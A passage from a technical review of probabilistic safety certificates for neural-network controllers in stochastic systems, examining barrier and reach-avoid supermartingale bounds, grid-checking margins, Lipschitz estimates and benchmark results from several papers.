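The failure counts are hard to convert into rates because Zhi and colleagues give no total number of runs for this table. They drew 10,000 starting states and describe 10,000 simulated runs from each. The pole's 207 failures could be out of 10,000 runs, a rate of about 2 per cent, or out of 100 million, a rate of about 2 in a million.

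Pendulum's certificates are missing because the loop already fails at a radius of 0.01, not because of slack in the bounds. The worst-case claim is false, so no method could prove it. For CartPole at 0.01 and Tora at 0.02, no failures appeared in simulation, and the two-step method supplied the missing certificates. Of the twelve combinations of task and radius, seven have a certificate and the other five have failures in simulation.

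This is a coarse test, though, because it uses only three radii per task. CartPole's control loop becomes unsafe between 0.01 and 0.03, and the proofs may start to fail at a much smaller radius. The radii are also hard to compare between tasks. B1 tolerates an error ten times as large as CartPole does, but its state variables have different units and ranges, and its controller has a different size and was trained with a different algorithm.

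### Bounds over an infinite horizon

When UniQQ finds no worst-case proof, it looks for a lower and an upper bound on the safety probability. The lower bound is the barrier bound from the random walk with $\beta = 0$, which makes $B$ a supermartingale until the system fails. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a supermartingale that is never negative reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The safety probability from $s_0$ is therefore at least

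$$1 - B(s_0).$$

Each starting state has its own bound here, whereas the worst starting state set the bound for the whole random walk.

For the upper bound, $B$ stays between 0 and 1, and at every safe state

$$B(s) \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[B(s')]$$

for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The value then has to grow on average by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step. It cannot do this for ever without passing 1, unless enough runs end in an unsafe state. The chance of failing is therefore at least $B(s_0)$, and the safety probability is at most $1 - B(s_0)$, now with a different function $B$.

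The gap between the two bounds limits the error of each, as it does for the two bounds from a finite abstraction. Simulation is a weaker check over an infinite horizon because every simulated run has to stop.

For the upper bound, Zhi and colleagues also require $B$ to be lower on the unsafe states than on the starting states, but no function can meet this requirement together with the others. Suppose the highest value of $B$ is $M$. It cannot occur at an unsafe state, because $B$ is higher on the starting states. It cannot occur at a safe state either, because $B$ there is at most $\gamma$ times an average of values no greater than $M$, and so is less than $M$. Zhi and colleagues never use the extra requirement in the full version's proof, so the bound is valid without it. But the published training procedure enforces it, so the reported upper bounds cannot have passed the published check.

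Zhi and colleagues plot the bounds for each task at several radii. In all four tasks, the simulated safety rate lies between the lower and upper bounds, and the lower bounds fall towards zero. A lower bound near zero may still be tight, because the true probability of staying safe is also 0 if the pole always has at least a small fixed chance of falling within the next thousand steps.

The curves show means over 10,000 randomly chosen starting states. A mean of valid lower bounds is a valid lower bound on the mean safety probability of those states, but some states may have much lower bounds. If 9,900 states had a bound of 0.95 and 100 had a bound of 0.20, the curve would show 0.94, but a bound that holds for every starting state could be at most 0.20. The curves therefore can't be compared directly with the random walk figures, which hold for the worst starting state.

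A larger radius makes the loop less safe, which lowers the true probability, and it also makes the average value of $B$ after a step harder to bound. UniQQ divides the range of possible sensor errors into cells and uses the highest value $B$ could take in each cell. If the radius grows from 0.01 to 0.03 and the number of cells stays the same, each cell becomes three times as wide in every direction and the bound on the average gets looser. With four sensor readings, keeping the cells at their original size takes $3^4 = 81$ times as many cells at every grid point.

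### The margin between grid points

UniQQ checks the supermartingale condition only at grid points, so it needs a margin to cover the states in between. Let $\tau$ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and let $L_B$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the controller. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes $B$ by at most $\tau L_B$. It also changes the action by at most $\tau L_\pi$, and therefore the next state by at most $\tau L_f(1+L_\pi)$ and the value of $B$ there by at most $\tau L_B L_f(1+L_\pi)$. Adding the two changes in $B$ gives the margin

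$$\zeta = \tau L_B\,\big(1 + L_f(1+L_\pi)\big).$$

At every grid point outside the unsafe set, $B$ must fall by at least $\zeta$ on average.

With $\tau = 0.01$ and all three constants equal to 1, the margin is $0.01 \times (1 + 2) = 0.03$. If the controller's constant is 10, the margin is $0.01 \times (1 + 11) = 0.12$. A controller that reacts more sharply makes the certificate harder to find, even if it is just as safe. Bringing the margin back to 0.03 requires a grid four times finer, which has 16 times as many points for B1 and 256 times as many for a task with four state variables.

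The formula gives no margin for CartPole. Zhi and colleagues assume that the controller is Lipschitz continuous, but the CartPole controller pushes left or right with a fixed force. Its action jumps when the state crosses the boundary between the two choices, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

There is a more basic difficulty at the state where $B$ is smallest. Call the smallest value $m$. At the nearest grid point, $B$ is at most $m + \tau L_B$. After subtracting the margin, the average value at the next step would have to be at most

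$$m - \tau L_B L_f(1+L_\pi),$$

which is below $m$. But an average of values that are all at least $m$ cannot be below $m$, so the check fails at this grid point. The only exception is a minimum right next to the unsafe set, where the nearest grid point is unsafe and exempt from the check. $B$ is at least 1 there, so it is at least $1 - \tau L_B$ everywhere, and the certified safety probability is at most $\tau L_B$, or 0.01 in the example.

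This argument assumes that the system never leaves the state space on which $B$ satisfies its conditions. Zhi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in the published version, and the lower bound also depends on it. The proof in the full version's appendix doesn't avoid the assumption, because it requires the margin at every grid point outside the unsafe set.

So no certificate can pass the published check and give a useful lower bound over an infinite horizon. The bound $1 - B(s_0)$ is still correct. A suitable $B$ may well exist, for example one that is exactly 0 on a region the system never leaves, but checking a grid with a positive margin cannot confirm it. Zhi and colleagues report such lower bounds for all four tasks, so their software must have checked something weaker than the published condition. Until someone establishes what it checked, the reported curves are better read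 as estimates than certified bounds. Later methods avoid the problem by exempting a target region from the condition.

This problem affects the worst-case proofs less because $B$ may be negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a value of $-1$ may rise to $-0.9$ in one step, which allows a margin of 0.03. The main text's condition for two-step proofs allows a similar margin, because it requires $B$ after two steps to be at most a weighted sum of its values now and after one step. But the appendix instead requires $B$ to decrease strictly in every step at every grid point, which is impossible for the same reason as before. The two-step results for CartPole and Tora are therefore valid only if UniQQ checked the condition from the main text.

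### Linear and exponential bounds over a finite horizon

Over a finite horizon, $B$ may rise by up to $c$ per step on average, which makes room for the margin. The lower bound over $T$ steps is again the one from the random walk, with $c$ in place of $\beta$:

$$1 - B(s_0) - cT.$$

The check at the grid points now requires the average rise plus $\zeta$ to be at most $c$, so $c$ can absorb the margin, but a larger $c$ weakens the bound. $c$ must be at least $\tau L_B L_f(1+L_\pi)$, by the argument about the smallest value. This minimum is 0.02 in the first example and 0.11 with the sharper controller, so the bound reaches zero after at most 50 steps in the first case and 10 in the second, however safe the loop is. A grid ten times finer reduces the minimum loss over 50 steps in the first example from 1 to 0.1, but in four dimensions it has 10,000 times as many points.

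The formula for $\zeta$ does not include the perturbation radius, so the grid spacing, the horizon and the Lipschitz constants limit tightness even without noise.

The linear bound also subtracts the same amount at every step, even though fewer and fewer runs can still fail. If a system fails with probability 0.02 at each step, its true safety probability after 50 steps is $0.98^{50}$, or 36 per cent, while the linear bound is $1 - 50 \times 0.02 = 0$.

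UniQQ's exponential bound corrects for this. It follows from the condition $\mathbb{E}[B(s')] \le B(s)/\alpha + \beta$, which Chen and colleagues later analysed. Here $\alpha$ is above 1, so the amount added for each further step shrinks. Suppose $B(s_0) = 0.05$. With $\alpha = 1.02$ and $\beta = 0.025$, the exponential bound allows a failure probability of 0.165 after 5 steps, slightly more than the 0.15 of a linear bound with $c = 0.02$. After 50 steps it allows 0.82, while the linear bound has passed 1 and is useless. In Zhi and colleagues' plots, the exponential lower bounds also became tighter than the linear ones as time went on. According to the appendix of the full version, the exponential certificates took 6 to 10 per cent longer to compute.

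But the published theorem leaves out a condition. For example, suppose a system fails in its first step with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays safe forever. If $B$ is 0.5 at the start, 1 after a failure and 0 after survival, then $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$ satisfy every published requirement, and the formula gives a safety probability of at least 0.875 after two steps and more than 0.999 after ten. The true probability is 0.75 from the first step on. This case violates both the requirement $\alpha\beta - \alpha + 1 \ge 0$, which the older bounds include, and the weaker requirement that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. UniQQ's exponential lower bounds are therefore valid only if their constants satisfy one of these requirements, and Zhi and colleagues do not report the constants.

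There are also two upper bounds for finite horizons. The linear bound assumes that $B$ rises by at least $c$ on average from every safe state, but its proof wrongly treats the average as still rising after a run has failed. For the system that fails with probability 0.02 at each step, the formula can give an upper bound of 0 on the probability of staying safe for 100 steps, although the true probability is 13 per cent.

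The exponential upper bound is sounder, but it suits only systems that are certain to fail eventually. $B$ is at least 0 on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and it falls by at least $\epsilon$ on average in every step from a safe state. A run can stay safe only as long as luck keeps $B$ from falling below zero. If the change in $B$ per step always lies in a range of width $w$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such luck. For $T$ above $B(s_0)/\epsilon$, the safety probability is at most

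$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,(\epsilon T - B(s_0))^2}{T\,w^2}\right).$$

With $B(s_0) = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, the bound is 0.28 after 100 steps and 0.04 after 200. In these experiments, Zhi and colleagues used a large noise level for each task, and the exponential upper bounds were always tighter than the linear ones.

### Certificates that look two steps ahead

The first of the study's two remedies makes certificates easier to find. For the infinite-horizon lower bound, it lets $B$ rise by up to $c$ on average in a single step, as long as $B$ does not rise over $k$ steps. This helps with systems that oscillate, such as a pole that tips a little one way before the controller brings it back.

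UniQQ needed about 25 per cent less time overall with two-step certificates. The time for the lower bound fell by between 19 per cent (on CartPole, from 2,319 to 1,876 seconds) and 47 per cent (on B1, from 587 to 314 seconds). The number of state variables alone does not explain the running times. Tora has four, like CartPole, but its lower bound took 280 seconds, less than half the 587 seconds for B1, which has two.

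The price is a looser bound,

$$1 - k\,B(s_0) - \frac{k(k-1)\,c}{2}.$$

The case $k = 2$ shows where the loss comes from. The proof splits a run into its even and odd steps. Within each half, $B$ never rises on average, so Ville's inequality applies to each half. The even half starts at $B(s_0)$, so the chance that $B$ ever reaches 1 there is at most $B(s_0)$. The odd half starts one step later, when $B$ may have risen to $B(s_0) + c$ on average, so the chance there is at most $B(s_0) + c$. A failure can happen in either half, so the proof adds the two bounds and gets $2B(s_0) + c$.

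If $B(s_0) = 0.05$ and $c = 0.02$, the two-step bound is 0.88, compared with 0.95 for a one-step certificate with the same starting value, so the permitted failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.12. With $k = 5$, the bound drops to 0.55. Looking further ahead therefore helps only if it leads to a much lower $B(s_0)$ or if no one-step certificate exists. It doesn't solve the problem with the margin either, because the average value of $B$ after two steps, like the average after one, cannot be below its minimum.

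For worst-case proofs, however, the two-step version gives the same conclusion as the one-step version, that no permitted noise causes a failure, and takes 33 to 45 per cent less time, according to the appendix of the full paper. Work on multi-step conditions has continued in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) and, for plants without a known model, in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026).

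### Training towards the simulated safety rate

The second remedy changes the training objective. The conditions on $B$ make a bound valid but not necessarily tight. For example, a function that equals 1 everywhere satisfies the basic supermartingale conditions but certifies only that the safety probability is at least 0.

Zhi and colleagues therefore simulate the loop from each starting state in the grid and record the fraction $f_s$ of runs that stay safe. The training then adds the penalty

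$$\max\big(0,\ f_s - (1 - B(s))\big),$$

averaged over those states. It is positive whenever the bound $1 - B(s)$ is below the simulated rate. If simulation gives 0.98 and the bound is 0.80, the penalty is 0.18, and training pushes $B$ down at that state. Once the bound reaches the simulated rate, the penalty disappears. For finite horizons, the penalty adds up the shortfalls at every step up to $T$.

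Simulation errors cannot invalidate the final bound as long as the check afterwards is sound. An inaccurate simulated rate only gives training the wrong target. If the target is higher than the true rate, no valid certificate can reach it, and training has to trade off the penalty against the conditions.

With the penalty, the lower bounds improved by 47.5 per cent on average and the upper bounds by 31.7 per cent. The paper's introduction, however, gives 47.5 per cent as the largest improvement, not the average. Neither passage specifies what the percentages are relative to. If the true safety probability is 0.99, a 47.5 per cent improvement on a lower bound of 0.40 could mean a rise to 0.59, if it is relative to the bound, or to 0.68, if it is relative to the gap between the bound and the true probability. Both reported percentages also come from the infinite-horizon certificates, which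 have the unresolved checks. The comparison still supports the idea that much of the looseness came from training, because the controllers and the noise were the same with and without the penalty.

### How much depends on the choice of certificate

*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) shares two authors with UniQQ and describes UniQQ's two-sided bounds as resting on strong invariance assumptions. Its own upper bound reverses the inequalities of Chen and colleagues and needs no such assumption, so it also works for systems whose state can grow without bound.

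Their first example is another random walk. The point starts at $-0.9$, moves by a uniform random amount between $-1$ and 1 at each of 10 steps, and has to stay at or below 0. In simulation it does so with probability 0.4794. The table gives the upper bounds for polynomial certificates of different degrees, for three values of the constant $\alpha$, which the user must choose in advance.

| Degree | $\alpha = 1.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.95$ |
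|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8 | 0.8340 | 0.9138 | 0.9990 |
| 10 | 0.7847 | 0.7012 | 0.8001 |
| 12 | 0.7610 | 0.6992 | 0.6846 |
| 14 | 0.7183 | 0.5837 | 0.5141 |

The bound ranges from useless to within 0.035 of the simulated value, even though the system, noise and horizon are the same in every cell. The best $\alpha$ also changes with the degree. At degree 8 the best value is 1.1, and 0.95 gives an almost useless bound, but at degree 14, 0.95 gives a better bound than 1.1. Someone who tested only one setting could easily blame the system for slack that came from the certificate.

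A second example used a predator-prey model with 50 steps. A polynomial of degree 12 gave an upper bound of 0.8202, compared with a simulated value of 0.8141. An older condition, which requires the certificate to stay below a fixed limit, gave 0.9445 at the same degree. Xue and colleagues leave the automatic choice of $\alpha$ to future work. They also note that higher degrees take more computation. A polynomial of degree 14 in the pole's four variables would have 3,060 coefficients.

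Theoretical results also support the view that much of the slack is avoidable. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification in Stochastic Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) reports conditions, derived from the backward recursion, that are necessary and sufficient for bounding the safety probability over an infinite horizon. With such conditions, any remaining slack comes from searching for a function and checking it.

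These examples contain no neural-network controller, so they do not show how the bounds in UniQQ's four tasks would change with the radius with the best possible certificate. Showing that would require an experiment that keeps the controller fixed, varies the radius, and tunes the certificate separately at each radius.

UniQQ also assumes that the engineer knows the distribution of the noise. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and uses a finite set of recorded disturbances instead. Its bounds hold only at a chosen confidence level. A more complex certificate needs more samples for the same guarantee, so the flexibility that tightened the polynomial bounds also requires more data when the noise distribution is unknown.

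## Certifying a 99.9999 per cent chance of reaching the goal safely

The problem with UniQQ's infinite-horizon bounds was that its check required the certificate to fall on average at every safe grid point, but no function can fall below its own minimum. A task with a goal avoids this problem. If a controller only has to bring a pendulum upright without entering an unsafe state on the way, the certificate can stop falling once the pendulum is upright, so its minimum can lie inside the goal region.

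The number to bound is the reach-avoid probability, the chance that the system reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state. There is no deadline for reaching the goal, and the bound doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) certified reach-avoid probabilities of 99.9999 per cent for neural-network controllers, a bound that permits one failure in a million runs.

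### A certificate that falls until the goal

Let $\rho$ be the probability that the engineer wants to prove. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function $V$ of the state that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

- $V(x) \le 1$ at every starting state.
- $V(x) \ge \dfrac{1}{1-\rho}$ at every unsafe state.
- $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, at every state $x$ outside the goal where $V(x)$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$.

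Here $x'$ is the next state. Except for the goal and the strict decrease by $\varepsilon$, this is the barrier function from the random walk, rescaled so that the unsafe level is $1/(1-\rho)$ instead of 1.

For $\rho = 0.99$, a run can fail only if $V$ climbs from at most 1 to at least 100. Since $V$ falls on average, Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to 1 in 100. The strict fall also rules out runs that continue forever without failing or reaching the goal. $V$ starts at no more than 1, loses at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average and can't go below zero, so the average number of steps before the run reaches the goal or $V$ reaches 100 is at most $1/\varepsilon$. At least 99 per cent of runs therefore reach the goal without failing.

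The conditions do not force a gap like the one $\beta$ caused in the random walk. Adding $\varepsilon$ times the average number of remaining steps to the true failure probability from each state gives a sum that falls by exactly $\varepsilon$ per step. Dividing this sum by its largest value on the starting states gives a function that meets all the conditions except perhaps continuity, and its bound approaches the true probability as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves the related result that, under some assumptions, conditions with a discount factor are necessary as well as sufficient for a whole set of starting states.

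### The learner and the verifier

*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that finds and checks such a function. The loop starts with a controller from ordinary reinforcement learning. As in UniQQ, a learner trains a neural network $V$, and a verifier checks it on a grid and returns any violations as counterexamples for further training.

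In Badings and colleagues' version, the controller and the certificate each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The learner keeps 90,000 random states and up to 30,000 counterexamples, and draws a quarter of each training batch from the counterexamples. It estimates the average of $V$ after a step from 16 noise samples, which is enough for training but not for a proof. The verifier instead bounds the average with noise cells, as UniQQ does, using 144 in most two-dimensional tasks. The loop typically takes 3 to 10 rounds.

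The learner also adjusts the controller, so a successful run certifies the final controller, which may differ from the one the engineer supplied. This makes it harder to judge tightness from the results, because some of the improvement can come from a system that is safer or easier to verify. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the same loop can keep the controller fixed and train only the certificate.

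### Why a higher probability needs a finer grid

Suppose the nearest unsafe state is a distance $d$ from a starting state. $V$ is at most 1 at one of them and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at the other, so its Lipschitz constant $L_V$ satisfies

$$L_V \ \ge\ \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{1-\rho} - 1\right).$$

The verifier checks the third condition at the centre $c$ of each grid cell and needs a margin for the rest of the cell, much as UniQQ does. It requires

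$$\mathbb{E}[V(c')] < V_{\text{low}}(c) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V L_f (1 + L_\pi),$$

where $c'$ is the state after $c$, $V_{\text{low}}(c)$ is a lower bound on $V$ in the cell and $\tau$ is the grid spacing. $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the controller.

In a cell that contains a starting state, $V_{\text{low}}$ is at most 1, and the average on the left can't be negative. So $\tau K$ must be below 1 there, and a steeper $V$ requires a smaller $\tau$. The table shows the effect for $d = 1$ and $L_f = L_\pi = 1$. The cell counts are for two state variables and cover the region where $V$ is around 1 or lower.

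| Required probability $\rho$ | Smallest possible $L_V$ | Largest possible spacing | Cells per unit of area | Smallest possible $L_V$ with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.056 | 324 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.005 | 39,000 | 4.6 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 0.0000005 | 4 trillion | 13.8 |

Each additional 9 in the required probability makes the certificate about ten times as steep and multiplies the number of cells by about 100 in two dimensions, or about 10,000 in four.

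### Taking the logarithm

Badings and colleagues avoid this growth by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The network $V$ now has to be at most 0 on the starting states and at least $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ on the unsafe ones. Outside the goal, and below the unsafe level, it has to satisfy

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x')}\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

Then $e^V$ is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the guarantee is the same. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant drops to $\frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$, which gives the last column of the table. Raising the guaranteed probability from 90 to 99.9999 per cent now makes the certificate only six times as steep.

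The grid check changes in the same way:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(c')}\big] < V_{\text{low}}(c) - \tau K.$$

Moving within a cell changes $V$ at the next state by at most $\tau K$, so it changes $e^V$ by at most a factor of $e^{\tau K}$. The margin is therefore a percentage of the certificate's value instead of a fixed amount. With $\rho = 0.9999$, $\tau = 0.001$ and $K = 20$, a cell where $V_{\text{low}} = 5$ has $e^V$ of at least 148.4, and the check allows an average of up to 145.5 after the next step. A fixed margin would need a Lipschitz constant for $e^V$ over the whole state space, which is $K/(1-\rho) = 200{,}000$. It would subtract 200 and leave a limit of $-51.6$, which $e^V$ cannot meet because it is always positive. To allow 145.5, the fixed margin would need a spacing of about 0.000015, more than 60 times finer in each direction.

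The logarithm also has a price. The exponential function curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $e^V$ is at least $e$ raised to the average of $V$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x')}\big] \ge \mathbb{E}[V(x')].$$

The new condition is therefore stricter than requiring $V$ itself to fall on average. Badings and colleagues state the inequality correctly but wrongly conclude from it that the condition is easier to satisfy. Suppose $V$ is 1 now and will be either 0 or 1.8 after the next step, with equal probability. Its average falls to 0.9, but the logarithm of the average of $e^V$ rises to 1.26, so the condition fails.

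How much this matters depends on the noise. If the change in $V$ per step is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $V$ has to fall by more than $s^2/2$ per step on average. For example, suppose a point on a line drifts towards its goal, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 per step and an unsafe region a distance 1 behind its start. A certificate with a slope of 13.8 has $s = 1.38$, so $V$ has to fall by more than 0.95 per step on average, which means the point has to drift by more than 0.069 per step. This requirement reflects a real risk, because in the continuous-time version of this walk, a drift of 0.069 gives a true failure probability of one in a million, exactly the bound the certificate proves.

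### Tighter Lipschitz bounds and local refinement

The margin $\tau K$ also depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the Lipschitz constants of the two networks. Computing them exactly is intractable for large networks. A standard bound multiplies together the largest possible amplifications of the layers, which is loose because the input that one layer amplifies most may have little effect on the output.

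Badings and colleagues use a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons as an example:

$$N(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - y) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x).$$

Distances here are sums of absolute differences. Changing $x$ by 1 can change the two hidden neurons by 4 and 1, a total of 5. The output layer multiplies a change by at most 2, so the standard bound is $2 \times 5 = 10$. But the factor of 2 applies only to the neuron that changes by 1. Weighted norms account for this by weighting each neuron in proportion to its effect on the output, here $\tfrac12$ and 1. The weighted change in the hidden layer is $\tfrac12 \times 4 + 1 = 3$, and the bound falls to $2 \times 3 = 6$.

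The verifier can also tighten the bound by writing $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ as half of $v$ plus half of $|v|$. For the linear half, it can multiply the layers together before measuring the amplification, so that positive and negative effects cancel. This gives an amplification of 2, and averaging it with the 6 gives 4, which is the exact Lipschitz constant because the output rises by 4 per unit of $x$ when only the first neuron is active.

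An algorithm that works backwards from the output finds the best weights in a single pass. Once compiled, the whole calculation takes 0.0002 seconds. LipBaB, a solver that can find exact Lipschitz constants given enough time, took half a second to find a first bound, and that bound was 40 per cent larger on average. It usually took more than 100 seconds to find a better one.

On real networks the fast bound is still loose. For the simplest benchmark, a linear system with two state variables, the average bound for the certificate network at $\rho = 0.999999$ was 83.7, while LipBaB's lower bound was 15.2. The distance between starting and unsafe states is 1.15, so the theory requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 12. With the published constants for this system, the margin $\tau K$ is about 2.9 at a grid spacing of 0.01 and 0.29 at 0.001. Jensen's inequality loses at most about 0.07 per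 step, even if the certificate is as steep as the bound allows. The grid and the Lipschitz bounds therefore add much more slack here than the logarithm does.

Local refinement, like branch and bound, splits only the cells that fail the check. Before splitting a cell, the verifier tests whether the certificate violates the condition at the cell's centre. If it does, no finer grid can help, and the verifier returns that point as a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the cell by an amount that depends on how far the cell was from passing.

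### What Badings and colleagues could verify

They tested four versions of their method: with the logarithm, with the improved Lipschitz bounds, with both, and with neither. They ran each version with ten random seeds, allowed 30 minutes per run, and counted a probability as verified if at least eight seeds succeeded. The table gives the highest probability that each version verified and the average time it took.

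| System (state variables) | Both improvements | Logarithm only | Lipschitz bounds only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system (2) | 0.999999, 42 s | 0.999999, 51 s | 0.9999, 545 s | 0.999, 699 s |
| Linear system, hard layout (2) | 0.999999, 175 s | 0.99, 668 s | none | none |
| Pendulum (2) | 0.999999, 137 s | 0.999999, 218 s | 0.9, 191 s | 0.8, 721 s |
| Collision avoidance (2) | 0.999999, 137 s | 0.999999, 227 s | 0.99, 391 s | 0.8, 252 s |
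| Triple integrator (3) | 0.999999, 454 s | 0.999999, 1,197 s | 0.9, 1,208 s | failed at 0.9 |
| Planar robot (3) | 0.9999, 400 s | none | none | none |

The logarithm made the larger difference on most of these systems, and it nearly eliminated the extra time needed to certify a higher probability. With both improvements, the linear system took 47 seconds at a probability of 0.8 and 42 seconds at 0.999999. With neither, the time rose from 88 seconds at 0.8 to 699 seconds at 0.999. The comparison doesn't include a version without local refinement, so how much local refinement contributed is unknown.

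In the hard layout, obstacles lie only 0.4 from the starting states, between them and the goal. Without the logarithm, the method failed there even at a probability of 0.8, the lowest tested, where the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is only 10. The obstacles therefore add a difficulty beyond the required probability, because the certificate has to peak over each one and still decrease along every route around it.

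The method could not verify a probability of 0.999999 for the planar robot. For a drone with four state variables, it verified probabilities of up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but succeeded on only five of ten seeds. Badings and colleagues tested no larger system and name the number of state variables as the main limit on scalability.

The choice of initial controller mattered less. Most runs succeeded when the two-dimensional tests at 0.999999 were repeated with controllers from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, trained without the usual penalty on large Lipschitz constants. However, no single setting of the training parameters worked for every system. Controllers with more training tended to take longer to verify. For one algorithm on the linear system, the average time rose from 171 seconds after 10,000 training steps to 334 seconds after a million.

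A bound of 0.999999 is at most one in a million below the true probability. Simulation could hardly check it, because ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million runs without a failure for each starting state. The bound may still greatly overstate the failure probability in relative terms, because the noise in these benchmarks is bounded and some of the final controllers may never fail.

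Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, attribute part of the scaling problem to using one function for all time steps, which requires large networks. Their certificates can change from step to step, and the reach-avoid supermartingale is a special case. For a finite horizon, the bound subtracts a separate $\beta_i$ for each step instead of the same worst-case $\beta$. The certificates are polynomials, so there is no certificate network to verify, but the dynamics must be polynomial or approximated by polynomials.

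### Certificates in continuous time

A real pendulum also moves between the controller's steps, and a model with discrete steps only approximates its motion. Engineers describe continuous motion under random noise with a stochastic differential equation,

$$dx = f(x,u)\,dt + g(x)\,dw,$$

where $f$ gives the motion without noise, $u$ is the controller's action and $g$ sets the strength of the noise $w$. The certificate then needs a negative average rate of change. With one state variable, this rate is

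$$\mathcal{G}[V] = f\,V' + \tfrac12\, g^2\, V''.$$

The second term comes from the noise, and leaving it out can give the wrong answer. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example $dx = 0.4x\,dt + \sigma x\,dw$. Without noise, $x$ grows without limit from any positive start, but if $\sigma$ is above about 0.89, the noise drives $x$ to zero.

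As before, $V$ is never negative, at most 1 on the starting states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe ones. The reach-avoid probability is then at least $1 - 1/\beta$, so a probability of 0.95 needs $\beta = 20$. The verifier now has to bound second derivatives instead of averaging over noise cells. This rules out ReLU networks for the certificate, because their slope jumps. Neustroev and colleagues found that their interval bounds on $\mathcal{G}[V]$ were much looser than those on $V$ itself.

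They trained the certificate on sampled states, then checked it cell by cell, splitting every cell that failed. To leave room for loose bounds, they trained for a somewhat higher probability than they needed. They could also certify, with a separate probability, that the system stays in the goal region after it arrives. Both test systems had two state variables, and the controllers were fixed.

*Training with Hard Constraints* makes the proof part of training. Its method, Hard-SAT, divides the state space into cells and bounds the worst violation of each condition in each cell. The training loss is the sum of these bounds, so the certificate is valid once the loss reaches zero. During training, the method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

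The next table compares this method with the earlier one by Neustroev and colleagues at a required probability of 0.95. The figures are averages over five runs. Geometric Brownian motion is a system whose noise grows in proportion to its state, and it can have any number of variables.

| System (state variables) | Earlier method: cells | Earlier method: time | Hard-SAT: cells | Hard-SAT: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
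| Inverted pendulum (2) | 49,306 | 129 s | 9,227 | 423 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion (2) | 92,911 | 54 s | 607 | 14 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion (3) | 434,186 | out of memory | 7,319 | 640 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion (4) | not run | | 61,228 | 1.2 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion (5) | not run | | 342,208 | 31.7 hours |

Hard-SAT needed far fewer cells, but this did not always save time. On the pendulum, it used less than a fifth of the cells but took more than three times as long. Going from four to five variables multiplied the number of cells by 5.6 and the time by 27.

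These results probably understate how hard it is to scale to larger controlled systems. Only the pendulum has a neural-network controller. Geometric Brownian motion has a simple linear one that pushes the state towards zero. The task also changes with the number of variables, because the unsafe region inside the state space takes up 10 per cent of the volume with two variables and 0.01 per cent with five. The runs with four and five variables also used smaller certificate networks than the runs with two and three.

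### Gaps that come from the requested probability

Hard-SAT can also train the controller and the certificate together, with one loss for both. *Training with Hard Constraints* reports four such systems:

| System (state variables) | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 3,944 | 291 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion with its goal away from zero (2) | 1,681 | 342 s |
| Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos (3) | 68,502 | 3.9 hours |
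| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, moving from near-hover to forward flight (3) | 167,411 | 22.8 hours |

The controllers are small. The aircraft's has one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and the Lorenz system's is linear.

All four systems have a certified probability of 0.95 and a simulated one of 1.0. The certified value is 0.95 because the researchers requested it, so the difference of 0.05 doesn't show how loose the method is. Once the certificate reaches 20 on the unsafe states and meets the other conditions, the loss is zero and training stops. Nothing in the loss rewards a higher value. Suppose the true probability is 0.999 and the method could prove 0.99. Requesting 0.95 then produces a gap of 0.049, of which 0.04 comes from the request and 0.009 from the method.

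For Badings and colleagues' linear system, someone who asked only for a probability of 0.8 would have reported a gap of almost 0.2, although the same method could prove 0.999999 in about the same time. To find the highest probability a method can prove, one has to raise the requested probability until the method fails. For the planar robot, the method starts to fail somewhere between 0.9999 and 0.999999 under the 30-minute limit.

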